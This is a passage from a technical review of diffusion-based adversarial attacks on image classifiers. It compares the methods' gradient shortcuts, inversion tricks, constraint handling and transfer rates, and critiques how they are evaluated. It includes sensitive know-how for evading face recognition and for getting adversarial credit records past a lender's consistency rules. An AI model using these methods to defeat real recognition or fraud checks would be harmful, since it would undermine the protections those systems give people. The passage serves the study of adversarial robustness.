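Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, use ACA's kind of update for their own attack, APA:

m ← m + g / ‖g‖₁

z_T ← Π [ z_T + η · sign(m) ]

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z_T, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. This update is similar to PGD, but it changes the starting noise and takes its direction from m, a running total of past gradients, so one unusual gradient rarely reverses the search. APA takes ten steps of size η = 0.04, just enough to reach its limit κ of 0.4. SCA uses the same number and size of steps, but its limit is 0.1. The numbers in the starting noise have a typical size of 1.

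Limiting δ does not reliably limit how much the picture changes. In SCA, Zihao Pan and colleagues report that even small changes in latent space can alter the finished image significantly. Jiang and colleagues found the same with DDIM inversion. The unaltered starting noise reproduced nearly the original photograph, but adding a little noise to it could destroy the resemblance, especially if an attacker had chosen the added noise. An editing attack therefore needs another way to preserve the content.

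### Gradients through the denoiser

An exact g requires backpropagation through every denoising step, with memory that grows with the number of steps. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, measured a peak of 37.9 GB for their attack without any memory saving. (Yi Pan, who led this work, is not the Zihao Pan of SCA.)

ACA uses a shortcut called the skip gradient to avoid computing the gradient through every denoising step. Solving the noising formula for the clean image gives x₀ as x_T divided by √a_T, minus a term containing the predicted noise. ACA treats the predicted noise as if it didn't depend on x_T, so the derivative of x₀ with respect to x_T is 1/√a_T. This constant scales the whole gradient, and it cancels because the update divides g by its total size and keeps only signs. The attacker therefore works out how each number in the finished grid should change and makes that change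 to the corresponding number in the starting noise. AdvDiff uses a similar shortcut when it adjusts its starting noise.

SCA replaces this with an estimate from random trials. The attacker draws a random direction dₙ, moves the starting noise a small distance r along it, and runs the whole sampler again to find out how the picture changes. Ordinary backpropagation through the classifier shows whether that change raises the loss. With ∇L for the gradient at the finished picture, the estimate over N directions is

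g ≈ average over n of [ ∇L · (G(z_T + r·dₙ) − G(z_T)) / r ] · dₙ

The method stores no intermediate steps, but each update needs N extra runs of the sampler. In Zihao Pan and colleagues' tests, which used the vision transformer ViT-B as the substitute, the skip gradient fooled ViT-B on 59.6% of images and the random estimate fooled it on 89.0%. Average success on four other networks was about 23% with the skip gradient and 57% with the random estimate. The skip gradient isn't always this weak, since ACA reaches 87.7% on ViT-B with it. SCA uses a different sampler with only 10 to 20 steps, and the SCA paper says that so few steps magnify the error.

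APA comes in two versions, one using the skip gradient and the other gradient checkpointing. Checkpointing gives the exact gradient but takes more time, because it recomputes most intermediate values instead of storing them. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, Jiang and colleagues raised the attack's average success rate on nine other networks from 75.3% to 88.0% by switching from the skip gradient to checkpointing. Better gradients may not explain the whole gain, because the skip-gradient version used 50 steps and the checkpointing version used 10. The attack became weaker when they computed exact gradients through more than 10 steps, which they attribute to errors accumulating over long chains.

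IDATA changes the sampler so that the computer can run each step backwards exactly. An ordinary DDIM step doesn't allow this, because the network predicts the noise from the noisier image, which is precisely what one is trying to recover. IDATA keeps two copies of the latent, A and B, and updates them in turn:

A′ = c·A + d·ê(B)

B′ = c·B + d·ê(A′)

Here c and d are the constants of a DDIM step and ê is the predicted noise. Reversing the step means computing ê(A′) and solving the second line for B, then computing ê(B) and solving the first line for A. The copies also undergo a small mixing step, which is reversible too, so every intermediate value can be discarded and recomputed during backpropagation. The idea comes from EDICT, an earlier method for exact inversion.

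With this change, peak memory fell from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB and stopped growing with the number of steps. Average transfer success barely changed, from 67.1% to 67.3%. The method requires more computation, because every step needs two noise predictions and the backward pass has to repeat them.

Even with more memory, an attacker can't use arbitrarily many steps, because the edited image eventually drifts too far from the original photograph. Yi Pan and colleagues inverted photographs part of the way along a 50-step schedule and required the edited image to stay within a fixed perceptual distance of the original. Going back 20 steps gave the best transfer within that limit, while going back 24 exceeded it.

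### Keeping the photograph recognisable

Perceptual distance here is LPIPS, which compares the features a trained network extracts from two images and is 0 for identical images. In Yi Pan and colleagues' tests, ACA's images had an LPIPS of about 0.38, compared with about 0.13 to 0.21 for the other diffusion attacks. ACA limits how much it changes the starting noise, but this evidently isn't enough to keep the final image close to the original.

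One alternative, DiffAttack by Jianqi Chen and colleagues (2023), adds terms for the diffusion model's attention layers to the attack's loss. (An unrelated attack on purification defences has the same name.) Cross-attention connects parts of the picture to words in the prompt, and DiffAttack disturbs it to weaken the connection between the object and its name. Self-attention connects parts of the picture to each other, so keeping it close to its values for the original image helps preserve the layout.

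SCA gets its stability from a different inversion. It makes a noisy copy of the photograph at every noise level, with independent noise each time. It then works out what "fresh" noise the sampler would have had to add at each step to get from one copy to the next:

stored noise = (next copy − sampler's prediction of it) / σₜ

Suppose the next copy has the value 0.42 at some position, the sampler predicts 0.30, and σₜ is 0.2. SCA stores a noise value of 0.6, and replaying the step gives 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42, however poor the prediction was. If the attack shifts the prediction to 0.33, the replayed step gives 0.45. The stored noise still contributes 0.12, so each step adds back part of the photograph. A detailed caption from LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images, also guides inversion and denoising.

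In Zihao Pan and colleagues' comparison, this lowered LPIPS from 0.60 with ACA to 0.14 and raised structural similarity from 0.51 to 0.82. One image took 9.9 seconds on an A100 graphics card, versus 125 seconds with ACA, because the new sampler needs far fewer steps.

APA first trains the diffusion model on the photograph using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The training loss is the ordinary noise-prediction loss, computed on this single image. APA then attacks the starting noise. Jiang and colleagues call the procedure "preference alignment", a term that usually means tuning a model towards what people like, but APA uses no data on people's preferences. The two "preferences" are similarity to the photograph and the loss of the substitute classifier, and the useful idea is to handle them one after the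 other. When Jiang and colleagues combined both in a single objective, a stronger similarity term made the images more similar to the photograph but the attack less successful.

The attack stage has two more parts. In the last ten denoising steps, APA also guides the sampler with the substitute's gradient. Since the one-step estimate x̂₀ is unreliable when there is much noise, APA blends it with the original before giving it to the classifier:

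blend = √(1 − aₜ) · original + (1 − √(1 − aₜ)) · x̂₀

With 8% of the signal variance left, the blend is 96% original. The other part, called diffusion augmentation, averages the gradient over many variants of the image. It makes each variant by mixing the finished image and an intermediate estimate in equal parts, then applying random resizing, padding and brightness changes.

Step-by-step guidance and augmentation account for much of APA's success on other networks. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and the skip gradient, APA's success rate was 48.3% with neither, 54.9% with guidance alone, 62.4% with augmentation alone, and 75.3% with both. With neither, it transferred less well than ACA, which also used the skip gradient and reached 59.5%. Preserving the photograph may reduce transfer, and some of ACA's transfer may come from content it has damaged, but this is only a guess because the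 two attacks also differ in other settings.

IDATA uses a wavelet transform to split the latent into a coarse version at half the resolution and the remaining fine detail, and lets the attacker change only the coarse version. Yi Pan and colleagues argue that coarse structure carries the object's shape and matters to many networks, so the restriction should improve both transfer and appearance. In their test, it improved appearance, lowering LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, but it also lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%. The restriction had a similar effect without the reversible sampler.

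### How well the edits transfer

ACA, SCA and APA can be compared directly because all three have results for the same ten networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average success rate on the nine networks other than the substitute.

| Substitute network | ACA | SCA | APA, skip gradient | APA, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT | 56.9% | 57.5% | 65.9% | 77.5% |
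| MobileNet-V2 | 54.4% | 54.5% | 72.1% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 59.3% | 75.3% | 88.0% |
| ViT-B | 58.7% | 58.7% | 66.2% | 74.8% |

The SCA paper gives higher averages for its own attack, between 58.4% and 62.6%, but these include the substitute model, while ACA's don't. The table leaves the substitute out for both, which removes SCA's apparent advantage. SCA still matches ACA while changing the photograph much less.

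APA transfers much better than both, though its images probably differ more from the originals than SCA's do. Its LPIPS with exact gradients is 0.23, compared with 0.14 for SCA, but the two papers don't seem to measure LPIPS the same way, since ACA scores 0.60 in one and 0.37 in the other.

Yi Pan and colleagues tested a different set of networks, again with 1,000 images. The table includes the better of two pixel attacks designed for transfer.

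| Substitute network | Best pixel attack | ACA | Jianqi Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.7% | 60.5% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 38.7% | 41.8% | 39.3% | 43.0% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 55.1% | 64.2% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B (neither convolutions nor attention) | 30.9% | 55.2% | 53.1% | 56.6% |

Editing through a diffusion model beats the pixel attacks clearly when the substitute is Mixer-B, but only barely when it is Inception-v3. The differences among the diffusion attacks are small. IDATA leads the next-best attack by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points when VENOM and DiffAdvMAP, two others in the same test, are included. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these leads are weak evidence that IDATA transfers better. The memory saving is a much larger and clearer improvement.

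Yi Pan and colleagues didn't test APA. APA's 88.0% from ResNet-50 isn't directly comparable with IDATA's 62.7%, because the target networks differ and IDATA keeps LPIPS below 0.14.

All these success rates include photographs that the networks misclassified before any attack. The networks' average error on unaltered images was 6.8% in the first comparison and 10.6% in the second. The problem is larger in IDATA's tests on bird species and car models, where the networks already misclassified 22.4% and 25.1% of the clean photographs. IDATA's success rates with ResNet-50 as the substitute, 84.0% on birds and 86.3% on cars, therefore overstate the attack's effect. Ordinary crowd workers also couldn't settle whether the bird edits were valid, because few people could tell whether an edited bird still belongs to the same species.

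Zihao Pan and colleagues suggest that diffusion edits transfer across different kinds of network because the search stays near natural images and because the diffusion model has attention layers like those in transformers. As with the images generated from noise, some of the transfer may also come from pictures that no longer fit their original label, for example because the edit removed or damaged the object.

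### Fine-tuning the model and transplanting faces

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, attack face recognition. Their main experiment uses 500 photographs and a network that recognises the same 307 celebrities as in Na and colleagues' work, with 89.05% accuracy. After inverting a photograph over 40 steps, they adjust its starting noise, the parameters of the diffusion model, or both, to lower

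λ · LPIPS(x, x′) − KL(f(x), f(x′))

where x is the original and x′ the edited image. KL measures how far apart the classifier's two lists of probabilities are. The first term keeps the pictures alike and the second drives the classifier's answers apart. The attack checks the target's answer as it goes and continues until the label changes.

They also describe a method that needs no gradients through the diffusion model. It inverts a second photograph, of someone else, and uses Grad-CAM or a similar heat map to find the regions that matter most to the classifier. With M as a mask over those regions, the new starting noise is

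(1 − M) · (noise of the first face) + M · (noise of the second face)

The attack adjusts the mask until the recogniser no longer identifies the first person.

| What the attacker changes | Classifier used for the loss | Success | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | The target | 100% | 37.9 | 37 |
| Diffusion model | The target | 99.2% | 36.6 | 31 |
| Both | The target | 99.4% | 36.7 | 31 |
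| Starting noise | An ImageNet classifier | 59.2% | 115.0 | 206 |
| Diffusion model | An ImageNet classifier | 100% | 96.9 | 67 |
| Both | An ImageNet classifier | 100% | 94.4 | 65 |
| Masked transplant | None | 98.8–99.8% | 64–67 | 19–27 |

The FID between two sets of 500 unaltered photographs was 30.7, so the white-box results in the first three rows are close to the best possible score.

Wang and colleagues call the setting with the ImageNet classifier black-box. That classifier has learned to recognise objects, so its gradients carry little information about what distinguishes one face from another. The attack still succeeds because it can query the target and keep going, whereas an ordinary transfer attack doesn't have this feedback. The poor FID suggests that the attack mostly distorts the face until recognition fails, and Wang and colleagues describe these images as unrealistic and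 dissimilar to the originals.

The masked transplant, which needed about 15 queries on average, was compared with Latent-HSJA at 1,000 queries. The comparison is unfair to Latent-HSJA, which gets only predicted labels from the target, while the transplant uses class scores and builds its mask from the recogniser's gradients. Na and colleagues also found that Latent-HSJA keeps improving considerably after 1,000 queries.

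A more basic problem is that the transplant may change whose face the image shows. Wang and colleagues say the transplant works because the features that identify a face, such as the nose, eyes, chin and forehead, lie in similar places in most photographs. It replaces those features with another person's, so the recogniser may well be right when it no longer identifies the first person. The study counted any change of identity as a success, and its main results include no human judgements of who the face resembles.

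### Attributes inside the denoiser

Most diffusion attacks adjust noise, which has no obvious meaning. *SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts features inside the denoising network. (Its lead author, Zeyu Dai, isn't the Dai of AdvDiff.) The network compresses its input to a small grid of features in the middle layers before expanding it again, and earlier work on image editing had found that changes to this grid alter high-level content. SemDiff starts from random noise, so it edits a generated image instead of a real photograph, but the same features are available when editing a photograph.

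For each attribute, such as "smiling", a small network learns what to add to the grid. It trains with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. If ΔI is the change from the original image to the edited one and ΔT the change from "face" to "smiling face", both measured in CLIP's numbers, the loss is

1 − cosine of the angle between ΔI and ΔT

This rewards an edit that moves the image in the same direction as the text. The attacker then gives each attribute a weight wᵢ and minimises

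−log f(target class) − λ₁ · log g(original class) + λ₂ · sum of |wᵢ|

where f is the target classifier and g a second classifier that should still recognise the original class. Song and colleagues' GAN attack had a similar safeguard. The last term keeps the weights small, in the hope that slight changes to several attributes will do the work of one drastic change.

SemDiff applies these edits early in denoising, when the model determines the overall content, and gives the classifier the one-step estimate of the clean image. AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser act mainly on later steps, which determine the details. With ResNet-50 as the target, all three methods got 100% of their generated women's faces classified as men, and SemDiff had a slightly better FID (27.6, compared with 28.8 for AdvDiff and 28.3 for AdvDiffuser). On arbitrary ImageNet classes, SemDiff, using attributes such as fog and motion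 blur, succeeded 98.5% of the time and AdvDiff 99.1%, but SemDiff's FID was clearly better (29.6, compared with 33.6).

The attribute names are less reliable than they look, because an extra loss term trains each small network to fool the target classifier while it learns its attribute. Zeyu Dai and colleagues also tried the attack without this term. The table shows the success rate and, in brackets, the average size of the weights in successful attacks.

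| Attributes | Trained with CLIP only | Also trained to fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| Strong jawline | 45.6% (1.27) | 99.2% (0.50) |
| Bushy eyebrows | 69.3% (1.44) | 99.9% (0.73) |
| Five attributes together | 76.6% (0.41) | 100% (0.17) |

Training the "strong jawline" edit against the classifier more than doubled its success while reducing the weight by more than half, so the edit has probably picked up changes beyond the jawline that the classifier responds to. The hair-colour edits in *SemanticAdv* may likewise change more than hair colour.

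Some of the attributes also belong to the wrong class. To make a classifier call a dog a cat, SemDiff can add a cat's fur, short snout and pointed ears. At full strength, these would make the animal partly a cat. In one published example, the weights are only 0.005, 0.014 and 0.042, where 1 is the strength used in training, so the animal is still a dog. But with weights that small, it is doubtful that anyone would notice a change in its fur or ears.

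### Which changes a viewer could name

Almost all of these papers use the word "semantic", but the pictures differ widely.

| Attack | What changes in the picture | Could a viewer name the change? |
|---|---|---|
| ACA | Objects and their structure, sometimes with people or parts missing | Often, but the attacker doesn't choose it |
| Jianqi Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack | Textures look over-sharpened | Rarely |
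| SCA | Small details, such as the lettering on a coffee cup | Sometimes |
| APA | Slight adjustments, mainly in the background | Sometimes |
| IDATA | Slight, spread-out changes with no obvious artefacts | Rarely |
| Wang and colleagues, white-box fine-tuning | A small area of the face | Sometimes |
| Wang and colleagues, masked transplant | Facial features from another person | Usually, but the identity may change too |
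| SemDiff | Age, expression, fur or ears, in varying strength | Often, though the name may not cover the whole change |

These descriptions are based largely on each paper's sample pictures and its commentary on them, including its criticisms of rival attacks. They are weaker evidence than a test in which viewers describe the changes themselves.

SemDiff and the masked transplant come closest to a controlled change of content, because the attacker chooses an attribute or a donor face in advance. They are also the most likely to change the label. ACA makes large, visible changes that nobody specifies, so it can remove the object that the label refers to.

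IDATA, like SCA, uses "semantic" mainly to describe what should stay the same. Yi Pan and colleagues call the coarse part of the latent "semantically stable". Coarse structure carries the shape of an object, but a faint change to it can be as hard to put into words as a faint pixel pattern. Most of IDATA's images are better described as nearly imperceptible adversarial examples made with a diffusion model.

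Similarity scores can't settle whether an attack's changes have any describable content, partly because the diffusion model alters the photograph even without an attack. When Jiang and colleagues passed photographs through their LoRA-trained model without attacking them, structural similarity to the originals fell to 0.85. The copies fooled the classifiers 7.6% of the time, barely more than the originals' 6.8%. A version of APA that changes only the text embedding, not the starting noise, had a structural similarity of 0.82 and an LPIPS of only 0.09, and still fooled networks it hadn't used 62.1% of the time. Most of the structural difference therefore comes from reconstruction, and the part that fools the classifiers is too small to judge from that score.

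## What it means to constrain a diffusion model in an attack

Most of the attacks so far constrain the diffusion model, because a sampler that follows the classifier's gradient too far can produce an image that actually depicts the wrong class. ACA limits how far the starting noise can move, ScoreAG pulls the sample towards a photograph, and APA first trains the model on the photograph. All of these count as constrained diffusion, but the term covers four kinds of condition that guarantee different things.

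| Condition | What it asks of the image | How the sampler handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard set | It must lie in a set C that a formula defines | Moves any point outside C to the nearest point in C |
| Soft penalty | It should have a low penalty Φ(x) | Adds a gradient that lowers Φ |
| Learned distribution | It should be probable under a generative model | Samples from that model or denoises with it |
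| Text description | It must show what a sentence describes | Gives the sentence to the model as a prompt |

An attack can combine several of these.

### Projection onto a hard set

The basic method for hard sets comes from outside the attack literature. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, wanted samples that obey exact specifications, such as microscope images of a material with a given porosity. They treat sampling as an optimisation problem, in which the sampler looks for the most probable image at each noise level while every image along the way stays in C. One step is

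x ← P( x + γ · s(x, t) + √(2γ) · e )

where s is the learned score, γ the step size, e fresh noise, and P(x) the point of C nearest to x. If C is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, they prove that the finished sample lies in C.

The images within 8/255 of a photograph form a convex set, and for this set P clips each colour value, as the projection in PGD does. An attacker could therefore use this sampler to generate images that always stay within a pixel limit.

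Christopher and colleagues also tried projecting only once, at the end. On the material images, this gave the right porosity but visibly worse pictures. A model that took the porosity as an input produced good pictures, but they often missed the target porosity. Projecting at every step gave good pictures with the right porosity. It also worked for collision-free routes through a field of obstacles, although these form a non-convex set, which the proof doesn't cover. Every route it generated was valid, compared with 77.1% and 53.3% on two maps for a model without projection.

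Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, object that only the finished sample has to satisfy the condition, so projecting the earlier ones restricts the search for no benefit. The objection is especially strong for a pixel limit. Halfway through the noise schedule the image should be mostly noise, but clipping would leave it within 8 brightness levels of a clean photograph, and the denoiser never saw such an input at that noise level in training. HardFlow instead predicts the finished sample at each step and steers so that the prediction meets the condition. (It uses flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models that learn a velocity from noise to image.)

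A third option is to tighten the condition gradually. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, describe the set by a function h, with h(x) ≥ 0 inside it. If the starting noise has h = −5, the sampler requires h ≥ −5 at first, h ≥ −2.5 halfway through and h ≥ 0 at the end. At each step it makes the smallest correction that meets the current requirement. Corrections disturb the model least early on, when the noise is highest. The paper's bound on the change in the output distribution divides the squared correction by the noise variance, so a given correction adds 25 times less to the bound at a noise level of 0.5 than at 0.1.

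They report that every sample in their experiments met its condition. However, their proof assumes that each step satisfies the tolerance exactly, while the practical algorithm solves a linear approximation. They don't bound the error that can accumulate from this approximation.

### Penalties for broken rules

A soft penalty only makes a condition more likely to hold. The term that pulls ScoreAG's generated images towards a photograph works this way, and so does ordinary guidance.

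Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, use a penalty to repair adversarial examples after PGD has damaged them. Their method, CARDIFF, attacks a classifier of credit data rather than images. Six rules relate the columns of each record to one another (a rule of this kind might say that the monthly payment must match the size, rate and length of the loan). Φ(x) is the sum of the squared violations. The attack takes a few PGD steps to raise the classifier's loss, then a few DDIM steps to make the record plausible again, and repeats the cycle. After each DDIM step, it adds a correction

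x ← x + γ · δ, with δ = −∇Φ(x) / ‖∇Φ(x)‖

so δ is the direction in which the violation falls fastest.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD, an earlier attack that uses the rules | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD, its successor | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF fooled the classifier more often than PGD and broke the rules far less. CAPGD was the strongest attack but produced the least valid records. CARDIFF's average violation was still above zero, at 1.8, so a lender who checked the rules exactly could reject some of its records, though how many can't be worked out from the average.

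The choice of γ may explain part of the remaining violation. Dogoulis and colleagues derive a formula with two terms, one for the size of the violation and one for how well δ agrees with the diffusion model's own estimate of the clean record. They report that giving the first term almost no weight works well in practice. The size of the correction then hardly depends on how badly the record breaks the rules.

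The method needs a differentiable formula for each rule. For images, a limit on pixel distance has one, but "this is still a church" doesn't, unless another network approximates that rule.

### Diff-PGD: a pixel limit and a denoiser

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, combine a hard set with a learned distribution. Their attack, Diff-PGD, keeps PGD's loop and puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier f. With F for adding a little noise and removing it again, as SDEdit does, one iteration is

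x̃ᵏ = F(xᵏ)

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵏ + η · sign(∇ L(f(x̃ᵏ), y)) ]

where the gradient is taken with respect to xᵏ. The classifier receives the denoised image x̃ᵏ, while the step and the pixel limit apply to xᵏ. As in the counterfactual explanations of Jeanneret and colleagues, which use the same kind of filter without a norm limit, the gradient favours changes that survive denoising.

On ImageNet, Xue and colleagues used a limit of 16/255, ten iterations with a step size of 2/255, and three denoising steps of a 50-step schedule. The attack fooled two vision transformers on 100% and 99.6% of images. Backpropagating through the denoiser took about 20 GB of memory and 10 seconds per image. Treating the denoiser's derivative as a constant, much as ACA does, cut this to 4 GB and 5 seconds and still fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time.

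The attack ends with two images. The last xᵏ is certain to stay within 16/255 of the photograph because Π clips it. The other image is the denoised version of xᵏ, which looks more natural and which Xue and colleagues show as their realistic result. Viewers in their survey also found it more realistic than PGD's images. But this image isn't clipped, so it can exceed the limit. Three steps of a 50-step schedule reach roughly step 60 of 1,000, where the noise in Ho and colleagues' schedule has a standard deviation of about 26 brightness levels. The denoiser removes most of that noise but has to estimate the detail underneath, and its estimate can differ from the photograph by more than 16 levels.

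Other versions of the attack weaken the limit or drop it. To give part of a picture a chosen style, Xue and colleagues first repaint a region, such as a car's bodywork, to match a reference image, without using the classifier. They then run Diff-PGD on the repainted picture. This avoids balancing a style loss against an adversarial loss, but the limit now applies to the distance from the repainted picture, which may be very different from the original photograph. For printed patches that have to work in front of a camera, they use no limit.

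The diffusion model in Diff-PGD has no label input. It favours natural images of any kind, so a perfect picture of the wrong class would meet that constraint equally well. In the basic attack, the limit on pixel changes keeps the original object in the picture.

### Adversarial examples as samples from a product

In Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, the constraint is itself a probability distribution. With x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and w for the wrong class, the attacker draws samples from

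p(x′) ∝ S(x′ | x) · exp(−c · L(f(x′), w))

The first factor, S, is large for images similar to the original. The second is large for images that the classifier puts in class w, and c sets its strength. An image is likely to be sampled only if both factors are fairly large.

Many older attacks fit this scheme. They minimise a distance from the original plus a classifier loss, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent on that sum draws samples from the product, with S equal to exp(−c₁ · distance). If the distance is the squared l2 norm, S is a normal distribution centred on the original. Under a squared l2 penalty, "similar to this photograph" therefore means "this photograph plus independent noise of equal strength on every colour value". A handwritten digit moved three pixels to the left is extremely improbable under that distribution, although people would still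 read it as the same digit.

Zhang and colleagues replace the normal distribution with a generative model of similar images. For a handwritten digit, they train a small model on shifted, rotated and warped copies of that digit, so S contains exactly the changes they believe are harmless. For a photograph, they fine-tune a diffusion model on it and rely on what the model has already learned about how pictures vary. The classifier factor then shifts each denoising step by AdvDiff's rule, with the scale set to c divided by the number of steps and the gradient computed on the estimated clean image.

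The product can also pull an image towards really showing the wrong class. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from the classifier factor alone, an ordinary digit classifier gave vague shapes, but an adversarially trained one gave clear digits of class w. Multiplying the adversarially trained classifier's factor by a normal distribution produced the original digit with the shadow of another digit over it. To reduce the shadow, they switched to a loss that falls to zero as soon as w gets the highest score, and so stops pushing the image to look more like w.

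### A worked example in one dimension

Let x measure how far an attack changes a picture in some direction, with 0 for no change. Suppose the similarity distribution is N(0, 1), the standard normal distribution, and the classifier factor is exp(2x), so larger changes fool the classifier more. The product is

exp(−x²/2) · exp(2x) = e² · exp(−(x − 2)²/2)

which has the shape of N(2, 1), a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of 2. The classifier has moved the typical sample to a place that the similarity distribution considers rare.

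Suppose the attack should also satisfy |x| ≤ 1. Only about 16% of samples from N(2, 1) meet this limit. The table compares ways to handle the other 84%.

| Method | Samples beyond the limit | Samples exactly on its edge |
|---|---|---|
| Product alone | 84% | 0% |
| Similarity penalty four times as strong | 16% | 0% |
| Clip the finished samples | 0% | 84% |
| Project after every small step | 0% | About 14% |
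| Discard samples beyond the limit | 0% | 0% |

Strengthening the penalty turns the product into a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Fewer samples then break the limit, though some always will, and the typical sample fools the classifier much less.

Clipping enforces the limit but leaves most samples at its edge. After clipping, the samples average 0.92, compared with 0.49 for those that met the limit without it. The clipped samples therefore no longer follow the distribution that was supposed to make them natural.

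Christopher and colleagues' sampler does better because a sample that hits the edge can move back inside at the next step. This fits their finding that projecting once at the end damages images more than projecting repeatedly. The 14% figure assumes a step size γ of 0.01 and a long run, and smaller steps would reduce it.

Discarding samples outside the limit gives exactly the right distribution and takes about six attempts per sample kept. This is practical for one number, but a 32×32 image has 3,072. If each behaved like x, almost no sample would have all of them within the limit.

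### A sentence as the constraint

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from a written instruction instead of a photograph. Let S(text) be the set of images that show what the text describes, and A(text) the set of answers that would be wrong for it. The attacker looks for an image x with

x in S(text) and f(x) in A(text)

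This is close to the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, with a sentence in place of the class label. However, nobody can compute S(text).

Their method, InSUR, therefore enforces a distance limit instead. It runs the diffusion model to an intermediate step with the prompt, then continues with two separate runs, one ordinary and one steered by the attacker. The sampler clips the steered run at each step to keep the l2 distance between the two below a limit ε. The prompt guides both runs, but the enforced condition is the distance from a harmless picture that the model has just generated. In one ablation, raising ε from 2 to 4 increased the success rate from 52% to 76% and the perceptual distance (LPIPS) between the two pictures from 0.035 to 0.087.

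InSUR's main technical change is to compute the gradient using a rough prediction of the finished image, instead of only the current noisy state. It makes this prediction in up to four long DDIM jumps. With ViT-B as the substitute classifier, this raised the average success rate from 43.3% to 60.1%.

Hu and colleagues count an attack as a success only if the classifier gets the ordinary picture right and the steered picture wrong. They use the ordinary picture, rather than CLIP, as evidence that the steered one matches the text, because checking with CLIP would restrict the test to images on which CLIP itself is reliable. In their stricter test, the wrong answer must also fall outside the right answer's broader category. Calling a great white shark a tiger shark then doesn't count, and a canoe must be classified as something other than a boat.

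With ResNet-50 as the substitute, InSUR succeeded an average of 47.9% of the time in the stricter test, compared with 34.9% for VENOM and 31.8% for SD-NAE. These averages cover six networks, including the substitute, so they overstate how well the attacks transfer. Some of the changes can be described in words, such as fog around a castle or different lighting on a jellyfish.

The paired picture is weaker evidence than it seems. A correct answer from the classifier doesn't prove that people would see a canoe in the ordinary picture, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the generator isn't producing pictures that only the classifier would take for a canoe. Even if the ordinary picture does show one, concluding that the steered picture does too requires assuming that a small distance between them preserves the content, as norm-bounded attacks also assume. InSUR can also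 generate three-dimensional objects, but the classifier recognised only 21.5% of the ordinary ones. The reported success rate of 92.2% covers only those objects, and for the rest there is no evidence of this kind that they show what the text asked for.

### What one can check

Anyone with the original and altered images can subtract one from the other and find the largest difference. This check needs no model and gives the same answer every time, but it doesn't measure whether the meaning has changed. People agree that changes of 8/255 don't change the label, but that is a human judgment that the subtraction can't establish.

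Hard-constraint samplers extend this certainty to any condition that can be written as a formula, but they guarantee only that the formula is satisfied. Li and colleagues give the example of editing a facial expression while keeping the person's identity the same. The obvious formula for identity is the distance between two embeddings from a face-recognition network, but Qiu and colleagues' attack works by manipulating that distance. A sampler that keeps it below a threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that the image still shows the same person. The second classifiers in Song and colleagues' GAN attack and in SemDiff have the same weakness.

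Gadginmath and colleagues point out that their certificate is exact only in the space where sampling takes place. A latent diffusion model samples compressed grids, and its decoder isn't invertible, so a condition on the finished picture holds only up to the decoder's reconstruction error. InSUR uses the same pretrained latent diffusion model as SD-NAE and VENOM, so its limit ε presumably applies to the compressed grid and doesn't directly bound changes in pixels.

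A learned distribution does not guarantee that any single image resembles the original. The sampler draws from the product rather than from the similarity model, and the product can favour images that are rare under the similarity model, as the example with N(2, 1) shows. A diffusion model also supplies only the score, not the probability, so the attacker has no simple number to compare with a threshold. The model may also be wrong about which images resemble the original, and the classifier's gradient then tends to steer sampling towards those errors.

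### Do learned constraints follow human similarity better?

Defenders of learned constraints can reply that an exact check is of little use if it measures the wrong quantity. The pixel norm of a change is large when a digit is shifted, but small when a few altered pixels turn a 4 into a 9. A model trained on the ways digits vary should handle both cases correctly, though without a formal guarantee.

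Zhang and colleagues' digit experiment tests this, because one of its baselines uses the same classifier loss with a normal distribution for S. They made 1,800 targeted images with each method, adjusted the settings so that people would still see the original digit in about 90% of them, and had five annotators check this.

| | Normal distribution (squared l2) | Learned distribution |
|---|---|---|
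| Annotators see the original digit | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Fools the adversarially trained network under attack | 30.2% | 100% |
| Fools the same network without adversarial training | 17.4% | 61.4% |
| Fools a ResNet | 10.9% | 24.3% |
| Fools an adversarially trained ResNet | 8.8% | 18.5% |
| Fools a certified classifier | 12.3% | 39.2% |

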